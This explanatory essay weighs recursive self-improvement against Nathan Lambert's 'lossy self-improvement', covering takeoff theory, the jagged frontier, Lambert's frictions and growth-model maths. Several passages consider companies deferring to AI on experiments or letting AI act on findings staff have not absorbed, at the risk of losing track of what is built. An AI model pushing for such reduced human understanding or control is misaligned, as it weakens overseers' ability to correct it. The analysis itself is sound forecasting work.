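# Lossy Self-Improvement and Recursive Self-Improvement: Whether Uneven AI Capabilities Prevent an Explosive Feedback Loop

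## What recursive self-improvement and a jagged frontier mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI improves AI, and each improved version is better at making the next improvement. The idea was pure speculation in the 1960s, but it is now a practical question because AI systems write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. Some researchers expect the loop to end in an intelligence explosion, in which AI's own research drives rapidly accelerating progress that carries AI far past human level. Others accept that the loop exists but doubt that it will explode. In March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert named their position lossy self-improvement (LSI), in which AI is central to building AI but friction keeps the gains from compounding into an explosion.

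Much of the disagreement concerns the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary of AI ability. Current systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder to people. If building a better AI requires both kinds of task, the weaknesses might limit how fast AI can improve itself, or they might be fixed before they slow it down.

### What building a model involves

A leading AI model is a very large neural network that a company trains in two long stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, and software adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. This takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant, which the second stage, post-training, is meant to fix. Engineers show the model examples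 of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The company then adds software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a long job. In their survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness, and the model and harness together an agent.

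Deciding what those two stages should contain takes a lot of skilled labour. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training text, and tries it on small models because a full-size run costs too much for an untested idea. Colleagues evaluate the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and debate whether the gain will hold at full size. Someone also has to divide the computing power between competing experiments, training the next model and serving customers, because a chip used for one of these is unavailable for the others.

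AI has taken over more of the programming than of any other part of AI development. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that by May 2026 Anthropic credited its Claude models with writing or co-writing 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before it previewed its coding agent. OpenAI's president gave a similar figure for OpenAI. Language models also grade other models' answers and produce training material. In STaR, a method Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects among the attempts, and the model trains on the selected ones. AI has taken over much less of the decision-making. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many observers responded to Anthropic's figures by pointing out that human engineers still organise, direct and evaluate the larger effort.

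### From Good's machine to seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

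A machine that outdoes everyone at proofs and programming, but not at choosing what to work on, doesn't meet Good's definition, so his argument doesn't cover it. Today's AI systems are roughly of this kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned the argument into a proposal for how to build AI. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) uses the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the start to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The paper distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire but doesn't change the brains that acquire it. Self-improvement is strong when the gains improve the intelligence that produces them, and Yudkowsky knew of no natural process that worked this way.

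Fewer people remember that Yudkowsky expected this to start slowly. A young seed AI would have to begin by improving minor components of its own design, and the programmers would have to give it a plain measure of success for each. The paper also describes a stage at which AI has taken over a significant share of the work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. At a later stage, AI and programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are still better at it. A defender of lossy self-improvement could accept either stage as a fair picture of an AI company in 2026, but Yudkowsky expected AI to move past both.

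*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats self-improvement as a question of returns, asking how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. The paper compares this to a nuclear pile, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. If the average is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a rate that people can watch and control, and if it is well above one, the pile explodes. Yudkowsky called the corresponding outcomes for AI a fizzle, a combustion and an explosion. In a combustion, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy, and people have some chance to react. A self-sustaining loop therefore need not be an explosion, although the term "recursive self-improvement" is used for both.

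### Four claims under one name

Liu and colleagues describe improvement with a formula that simplifies to X′ = I(X, Φ), where an improver I takes the current system X and some feedback Φ and returns an updated system X′. The improver is whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. The process becomes recursive when the improver itself also improves. A company can repeat this loop a hundred times with the same improver and get a better product each time without any recursion.

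The phrase "recursive self-improvement" often combines four claims. The first and most modest is that AI helps with research, which is plainly true, since AI writes code and runs tests while people set the aims. The second is automated research, in which AI carries out research projects from beginning to end. Its limit is full automation, when AI can do every part of AI research without human researchers. The third is a self-amplifying loop, in which each better AI makes the next improvement larger or quicker to reach, whoever does the research. This doesn't require full automation. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count an AI that curates better training data for its successor as a recursive effect, and think it plausible that this already happens. The fourth is an intelligence explosion, in which a self-amplifying loop stays strong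 long enough to carry AI far past human level.

Each claim can be true while the more ambitious ones are false. A company could automate all its research and still see only steady progress if each discovery were harder to make than the last. A loop could also amplify itself for several rounds and then level off. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems typically slows to form an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. Anthropic's 80% figure for code is good evidence that AI helps, but weak evidence of amplification, because it doesn't show whether the code made the next Claude better at improving its successor.

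Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks enthusiasts what the "self" is. A seed AI was supposed to edit its own workings, whereas Claude writes code that Anthropic's staff use to train another model. The loop of 2026 runs through a company, whose budgets, chip supply and managers' decisions can each slow it.

### The jagged frontier, then and now

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. After testing the consultants' baseline performance, the researchers randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time), or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. One kind of task was to develop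 and market a new product, which called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case in which the right answer depended on reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that human graders rated about 32% higher, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Weaker consultants gained more, with the bottom half improving by 31% and the top half by 11%. On the strategy case, however, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 handled the numbers properly but missed relevant information in the interviews, and some consultants adopted its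 wrong conclusion.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues concluded from this that tasks of similar difficulty to a person can fall on opposite sides of the AI's limit, and that professionals get no obvious signal of which side a task is on. However, the trial measured people working with AI and included only one task outside the frontier. It established that the frontier was uneven in 2023 but could not show where else it was uneven, and GPT-4's specific weaknesses are now out of date.

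By late 2026 the contrast is far more extreme. AI systems have proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones. They have also shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Proof-checking software has verified all three results. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 elementary questions that leading models still do not answer dependably. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

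The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, ran every question six times on each of 18 models and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter standard. Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of wrong answers. The human testers did best on the visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on vision.

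The results are less bad for the models than the headline contrast suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel got wrong, so the scores don't estimate how often AI fails at simple things. One human tester, using pen and paper, got 90.8% of the final set's starting questions right, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy, and no human was held to the sixteen-out-of-sixteen standard. The gap is also closing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the visual families by the strict standard, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%.

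An AI's consistency matters more for training language models than its ability to count mugs, which has little to do with that work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes will finish a hundred-step job without error about 37% of the time. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed not making mistakes out of distraction among the advantages of computer programs over people, but warned that a real AI might not inherit it. Today's models haven't fully inherited it. They do catch many of their mistakes when something external flags them, such as a program crashing, which is one reason they do so well at programming.

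### Why checkable tasks come first

Another reason is post-training. The technique that most improved mathematics and coding is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem with a known answer many times, and a program checks each answer. Training then adjusts the parameters to make text like the successful attempts more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so a company can repeat the process on an enormous scale. Programs can also check code by running tests, and formal proofs by using a proof checker such as Lean to verify every logical step.

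These tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to check. But no program can score research judgment, which means choosing problems, weighing several aims at once and deciding which results to trust. It may take a year to find out whether a line of research was worth starting, and by then so much else has changed that it is hard to tell what to learn from the outcome. A company can have another model do the scoring, but Liu and colleagues warn that noise and bias in automated feedback can direct changes away from a system's actual weaknesses.

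Letting a model reason longer before it answers also helps much more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions and by 3.1 points on vision.

Salvaggio concludes that stronger performance on verifiable tasks does not show that models are advancing in the other ways that improving themselves would require. That seems right, but much AI research is checkable, such as whether a program runs faster or a change in training lowers the error rate, and skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others. Anthropic had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty, with "open-ended" meaning that both the solution and the criteria for success were unclear. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude Code's success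 rate on the open-ended problems rose from under 20% to 76% between September 2025 and May 2026. That rise makes it hard to treat the current frontier as fixed, although these are still software problems at one company, and solving them is quite far from deciding what to research.

### Two measures of progress

Arguments about the speed of AI progress rely heavily on time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long each task takes a person, then finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained and well-specified by design, so the measure leaves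 out research judgment almost entirely. A 50% success rate is also far from reliable.

METR is also running out of hard tasks, and it flags time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

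The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own versions, AECI and OpenAI ECI. The underlying technique is called benchmark stitching. If some models have scores on both an easy test and a hard one, a statistical fit can place both tests, and every model with a score on either, on one scale. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound framework for extrapolating capability. Its main attraction is that scores can keep rising after individual tests become too easy. However, the index covers only abilities that somebody has written a test for, and a single number cannot show jaggedness, since two models with the same ECI can have quite different weak spots.

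## Lambert's argument for lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects on 22 March 2026, Nathan Lambert predicted that AI progress would look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Lambert trains language models, specialising in post-training, and co-wrote the 2024 paper that named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He offers almost no measurements and argues mostly from his experience of which parts of that work are hard. That experience deserves some weight, but it doesn't establish the size of each effect.

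### What an explosion would need

According to Lambert, recursive self-improvement has to meet three conditions, and he thinks friction prevents it from meeting any of them. First, the loop must be closed, so that models can keep improving themselves and producing new models. Second, the loop must amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last. Third, it must keep running without losing efficiency, because friction would turn the exponential into an S-shaped curve early on.

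An explosion could happen without meeting these conditions in full. If each model brought the same percentage improvement as the last but took half as long to build, progress would accelerate. Growth can also continue despite some loss of efficiency. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile constantly loses neutrons, but the reaction still grows if enough of the others split atoms. Similarly, if each generation of AI would raise research output by 50% without friction, and friction wastes a fifth of the total, output still grows by 20% per generation (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

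Friction ends the growth only if it gets worse. If the waste rises to 30% in the next generation and 40% in the one after, the multiplier falls to 1.05 and then to 0.9, at which point output shrinks. Lambert thinks friction does get worse, writing that the more compute and agents a company throws at a problem, the more loss and repetition it sees. He gives reasons but no rate, and his forecast depends on the rate. He also doesn't specify the scale he means by "linear", and even a quantity that doubles every six months makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

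### The complexity brake

Lambert's general reason for expecting more friction is the "complexity brake", an idea from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since, in line with Joseph Tainter's thesis in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* that growing complexity brings diminishing returns. Lambert had already used the passage in April 2025 to answer *AI 2027*, a scenario with a fast takeoff.

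The patent figures are weak support. They count legal filings, which depend on fees and laws as well as on ideas, and a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. They also describe human inventors, whose brains did not improve as the problems got harder. Allen's argument considers only the growing difficulty of the problems, but in recursive self-improvement the researchers improve too, so the outcome depends on whether they improve faster than the problems get harder.

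Post-training offers better evidence that the work is getting more complicated. In a November talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), Lambert said the standard recipe in 2022 had three steps: train a model on human-written answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. By 2026, several developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain and then using the specialists to teach a single final model. Lambert also showed a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

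However, the same history is also evidence against the brake. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert describes how post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main driver of progress at the frontier in 18 months. Progress continued as complexity rose, at least while companies kept spending more.

Lambert made the idea more precise in September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). Scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it, imply that steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources. He expects AI's help with research to go mostly towards meeting that requirement. If he is right, research could become many times more productive and capability would still improve steadily, because each step would also take many times more resources. This is a better argument for linear progress than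 the patents are. However, it assumes that AI won't find a way around the scaling laws, which is one of the things researchers most want it to do.

### Is automatable research too narrow?

Only one of Lambert's three frictions is directly about the jagged frontier. He argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already lower a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this practice with a project called autoresearch. But lowering test loss doesn't always produce a model that people find more productive. A leading model also has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert thinks this takes a very different skill from improving a single score, and that the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together.

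During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to find better designs and settings for models automatically. One of its techniques was Bayesian optimisation, in which a program uses past trials to estimate which untried settings look promising, tests some of them, updates its estimate and repeats. Lambert recalls that the hype never changed his job. AutoML automated a search but not research as a whole, because people still had to define what the program searched and what counted as better. This precedent is much weaker evidence about language models, which can read papers, write new code and propose a different search. Lambert expects them to do more than AutoML did, though not enough to replace top researchers any time soon.

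His other example is the end of post-training. He estimates that over 90% of the challenge lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's abilities on other tasks. If this rule of thumb is roughly right, agents could achieve impressive results on a benchmark such as PostTrainBench, which tests their ability to post-train models, while barely reducing researchers' workloads.

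Interconnects readers challenged this part of the argument in the comments. One asked whether researchers won't eventually turn much of their work into tasks that are easy to verify, to which companies could apply enormous numbers of agents with little friction. Something similar is already happening in other professions. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger invertedpassion, describes a $10 billion industry that sells simulated workplaces to AI companies. An expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts, for example, designs a task with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy these simulations by the thousand to train their models. AI agents now help with the process.

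But somebody must know what success looks like before writing the criteria. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, made this point in September on a panel hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese-language account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, O'Neill distinguished automated research, which has a clear and measurable goal, from the open-ended science behind a paradigm change. His example was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of text. O'Neill regards that as a leap of intuition that no optimisation process would have produced, and nobody knows whether AI can make such leaps.

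The choice of goals can be partly checked, though. A company that has run thousands of experiments has a record of which ones proved useful, and it could train a model to predict this from the proposals alone. That should work for familiar kinds of experiment, but leaps like Radford's are too rare to supply many training examples. The reader's suggestion therefore probably holds for a large part of everyday research and for much less of the choice of direction.

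Progress in mathematics already supports the reader's view. Another commenter predicted that models would generate a nearly unlimited supply of useful mathematical training data, and that the best mathematician in 2027 would be an AI. A reply in the thread said that models are "quite awful" at creating data and better at making the most of existing data. In September, Lambert held that progress in mathematics is an exception, and that current techniques generalise much less well to harder, unfamiliar problems in fields where people can check only part of the work.

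### Ten thousand agents and one problem

Lambert's second friction is that adding agents brings diminishing returns. A company may soon have the equivalent of 10,000 remote workers in a data centre, but he thinks it will be nearly impossible to direct them all at one problem. He illustrates the diminishing returns with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture under which the parts of a job that can't run in parallel limit the speed-up of the whole. In his example, a researcher gains a lot by moving from writing code by hand to supervising three or four agents. A few people can get more value from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day.

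One commenter asked whether this friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The answer differs for each of the limits Lambert describes. The shortage of tasks is a limit on human managers, and a company could remove it by having an AI assign the work. Lambert anticipates this objection and says the models will soon hit the same problem, but he doesn't explain why an AI manager would run out of ideas at the same point as a person.

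The similarity of the agents is harder to fix. Copies of one model tend to try the same things. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If they all try the same approach, the chance stays at 1%. Training may make this worse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel's panel that models reuse the same story themes and characters' names after reinforcement learning. Companies can recover some variety by giving agents different instructions or mixing different models, but it is uncertain how much they can recover for research ideas.

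Lambert's final bottleneck combines the intuition of the best few researchers with the time it takes to run experiments. Experiments will still take time however clever the agents become, although better agents may need fewer of them. Reinforcement learning has slowed as the tasks have grown. In data from Microsoft AI that Lambert presented at Cornell, a typical attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 steps, compared with two minutes and one step for an instruction-following exercise.

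By September, Lambert saw more value in parallel agents. He wrote that a podcast with Noam Brown had made him appreciate how much companies can accelerate progress in the short term by setting thousands of agents to work on important, measurable problems. He doesn't count this as recursive self-improvement, because it comes from spending more on running models, which he considers a fairly predictable kind of gain. He also doubts that companies can keep devoting a constant share of their growing computing power to internal research once they have public investors to satisfy.

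### Who decides how to use the chips

The third friction is human control of resources. Research leaders decide which teams get computing power and which ideas to pursue, and Lambert expects them to keep doing so however good the models become. The improvements AI was making in early 2026 used less than $1 million of resources a day. He thinks companies are unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of computing power to run experiments from start to finish without people.

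How much this slows progress is unclear, even in Lambert's own writing. In March he said that it "isn't a substantial friction", although it would never go away. In September he called resources and politics a major factor in building strong models that AI could do much less to speed up. In *RSI's human factors* (December 2026), he argues that the industry underestimates how hard it is to organise large groups of people to build a model. He approves of Meta's decision to dismantle the group behind its Llama models, which was known for infighting, and start again with Muse. He uses xAI as a counterexample to show that turnover without a plan can stifle a company. He also suspects that better organisation helps the top Chinese companies keep up with far fewer resources.

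These cases are good evidence that organisation affects which company leads, but weaker evidence that organisational problems slow the whole field, because the frontier advances as fast as the best-organised company does.

Human control would also slow AI development much less if managers came to defer to AI. A research director who approves nearly every recommendation within minutes still has full authority but adds almost no delay. Competition gives companies a reason to defer, since one that deliberates for a week over each experiment will run fewer of them, though concern about safety gives them a reason not to. Companies choose how much to defer and can change that choice. Chips will remain scarce whoever allocates them, so even complete deference would not remove that source of friction.

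### What Lambert concedes

Lambert accepts much of the opposing case. He expects momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years, and he thinks coding assistants have made at least a year of rapid progress possible. He agrees that AI is already automating engineering, which lets companies run more experiments on the same hardware. He expects basic research on models to follow, with AI choosing architectures and training settings. He also allows that AI could pass the popular test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), directly replacing most remote workers, although its jaggedness means it won't resemble a human replacement. Asked in the comments for his AGI timeline, he answered "2026?" and added that by his own definition AGI mostly exists already.

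Automated engineering and routine optimisation give AI companies a lot of power to improve what they have, but Lambert denies that another stage will follow automatically. He thinks going further means coordinating thousands of agents or making discoveries on the scale of a new paradigm, such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. He worries that AI will make the industry very good at raising scores without producing such discoveries.

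He supports this by observing that "the bottom of every sigmoid [S-shaped curve] feels like an exponential." Greater model size made GPT-4 feel like magic in 2023, and by 2025 longer reasoning had brought a similar leap in mathematics and coding. Lambert expects AI-assisted development to make 2026 feel like a huge step too, but he sees no fundamental reason for progress to take off.

The remark is true, but it doesn't favour either side. In the standard formula for an S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how far the curve has risen towards its ceiling, so at a tenth of the ceiling the rate is still 90% of its original value. Early data therefore show how fast something is growing but very little about where it will stop. The ceiling might be just above today's models or far above human ability. Successive S-curves can also add up to long exponential growth. O'Neill compared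 this to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip, which looks smooth but depended on many separate breakthroughs. He cautioned, however, that progress could stall if the next advance requires a new technique that existing AI can't invent.

### Is "lossy" the right word?

One reader liked the essay but thought its name was wrong. The reader had expected "lossy self-improvement" to mean an AI that improves on one objective while getting worse at others, but most of the essay argued that structural bottlenecks rule out recursive self-improvement. Another commenter disliked the word "lossy" because it already has a meaning in information theory, where lossy compression saves space by discarding part of the data. Lambert told the first reader that he had spent a while looking for a better name, and that the idea needed a term to catch on "as a story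 people tell".

That comes close to conceding the point. The difference between a loss and a bottleneck matters because they have different remedies. Reducing the share of each gain that a process wastes helps immediately, whereas a bottleneck holds back the whole process until someone widens it. Lambert mostly describes bottlenecks.

AI training does involve literal losses. O'Neill told Patel's panel that a model can begin to lose its earlier general abilities after hundreds of small updates, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better because it changes the model's parameters very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that a model under continual training eventually stops improving, which is why companies go back and train a new base model.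 Lambert's warning about damaging a model in pursuit of the last 1–3% also concerns this kind of loss, and his title would suit an essay about such effects better than the one he wrote.

### Jagged and lossy are different properties

Jaggedness and lossiness can occur independently. Jaggedness is how unevenly an AI's abilities are spread at one moment, while lossiness concerns how much of each gain carries through to the next over time.

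| | Gains compound into an explosion | Friction prevents an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Jagged AI** | AI is superhuman at everything AI research requires, though it still fails at some simple visual tasks. Its research carries it far past human level in most fields. | AI writes excellent code but chooses experiments badly, so human judgment sets the pace. |
| **Evenly capable AI** | AI matches or beats people at every intellectual task, and each generation designs a better one faster. This is Good's ultraintelligent machine. | AI matches good researchers at everything, but ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, or experiments have to wait for chips. |

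The jagged explosion is the easiest case to overlook. For an explosion to happen, an AI only needs to be good at the tasks that AI research depends on, or good enough at some of them to repair its weaknesses at the rest. invertedpassion expects roughly this outcome, arguing that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way and that any superintelligence it produces will probably be jagged.

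The evenly capable AI that fizzles matters just as much for Lambert's case, because two of his three frictions would affect it. Balanced agents would still duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. If AI stopped being jagged, Lambert would lose only his argument from narrow research. Evidence that AI remains jagged does little to support his case unless the weaknesses are in skills that AI research requires, with research judgment the obvious candidate.

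### How his view has changed

Lambert's conclusion was the same in autumn as in March, but he had become more specific about what AI would speed up. In September he accepted that designing and testing experiments would soon go ten times faster, but not that forming hypotheses or building intuition would. He named human understanding as the key bottleneck because he expected people to get only slightly better at it. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), published in October, he predicted that models would be superhuman within a few years at engineering for large clusters of chips. He expected this to make experiments far easier but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Later that month, in an *Interconnects* post on benchmarks, he wrote that raising a score is easy compared with knowing which score to raise.

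Lambert treats human understanding as a bottleneck, which assumes that people have to understand each result before the work can continue. A company could avoid the delay by letting AI act on findings its staff hadn't absorbed, but it would run a serious risk of losing track of what it was building. Lambert would presumably answer that science consists largely of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, which he thinks many people overlook. The dispute is over whether AI agents would need human colleagues for that.

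Patel's panel unsettled Lambert somewhat, because he agreed with most of what Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill said about how current techniques work but was surprised by their forecasts. Schulman thought AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years and surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three or four. The summary Lambert published, which he had GPT-6 Astra write, puts O'Neill's estimate for the tenfold gain at five to ten years, but 张 reports that all three found two years plausible. On either account, people who share Lambert's picture of the technology can reach much shorter timelines than he does.

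Lambert has also asked whether the large companies know something he doesn't. He suspects that the growing alarm among their staff comes more from an anxious culture and from working alongside thousands of agents than from secret breakthroughs, but he is very uncertain about this. He put the question to Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026). Denain, who leans more towards fast progress than Lambert does, didn't think the figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic were strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, but he thought the public evidence was enough to take the feedback loop seriously.

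Lambert wrote in September that a foundational breakthrough that took imagination would change his mind. Willison (2026) quotes a forecast of something different, apparently from Anthropic. In it, Claude discovers compute multipliers, changes that make a given amount of computing power go further, "entirely by itself", and their number grows faster and faster. Lambert could accept the first half, since finding efficiencies is the kind of optimisation he already expects AI to take over. The second half contradicts him, because if multipliers kept arriving faster, returns would not be diminishing, even if no new kind of AI appeared.

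## Growth models: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Lambert expects friction to outgrow the gains from better AI, but he doesn't put a number on either. Economists usually compare the two with an equation in which research improves technology, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and the technology itself does the research. The result depends on the returns to research (r), the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, and published estimates fall on both sides.

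### The basic equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. Let L be research labour, counted in human researchers or their AI equivalents. The basic equation is:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is the proportion by which S rises per year, and c is a constant that scales it. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a given team's growth rate halves each time S doubles. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this form in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies.

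Both exponents have counterparts in Lambert's essay. Agents that repeat one another's work make λ smaller, and the complexity brake amounts to a large β. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

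With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore fades as S rises. AI companies have avoided this by hiring, and Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading ones have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Once AI does all the research, the company no longer needs to hire. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L gives:

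growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

The constant c now also includes the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so the dividing line is r = 1. When r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles software, which is more than enough to double the research effort again.

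### Three worked cases

Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of S takes 12 months. The rest depends on β.

| β | r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | Straight line |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Exponential |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | 4.4 years | Faster than exponential |

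With β = 2, the growth rate halves whenever S doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last and S grows linearly. With β = 1, the extra AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work, so S grows exponentially.

With β = 2/3, each doubling takes about 0.794 times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to no more than 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, however many doublings there are. In the model, S reaches infinity at that point. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and people who use such models expect them to break down before then.

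The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. An r of 1.5 could also come from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Each doubling would then take 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about 15 years instead of five. Two economists could therefore agree on r but disagree about whether society would have time to react.

### "Linear" on which scale?

Lambert's forecast in Interconnects of roughly linear progress fits either of the first two cases, depending on what he plots. If he plots S itself, a straight line means r is 0.5. If he plots a score that rises by ten points whenever S doubles, a straight line means S is growing exponentially and r is 1. After ten years, S has doubled about three and a half times if r is 0.5 and ten times if r is 1.

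Chess has the same problem. Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people often describe chess programs as improving only linearly, because their Elo ratings rise in a straight line. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, those odds grow exponentially. Ord doubts that either description is more correct than the other. The ECI is similar because it fits an S-shaped curve relating capability to test scores, so each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test question by a constant factor.

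Some measures can reach infinity while the AI remains fairly ordinary. Ord's example is the average time between failures. An AI that gets 99% of steps right fails about once in 100 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. If it becomes perfectly reliable, the time between failures is infinite, even though it may not have learned to do anything new. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

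The third case, a real singularity, would still bend upwards on either scale, because if S goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

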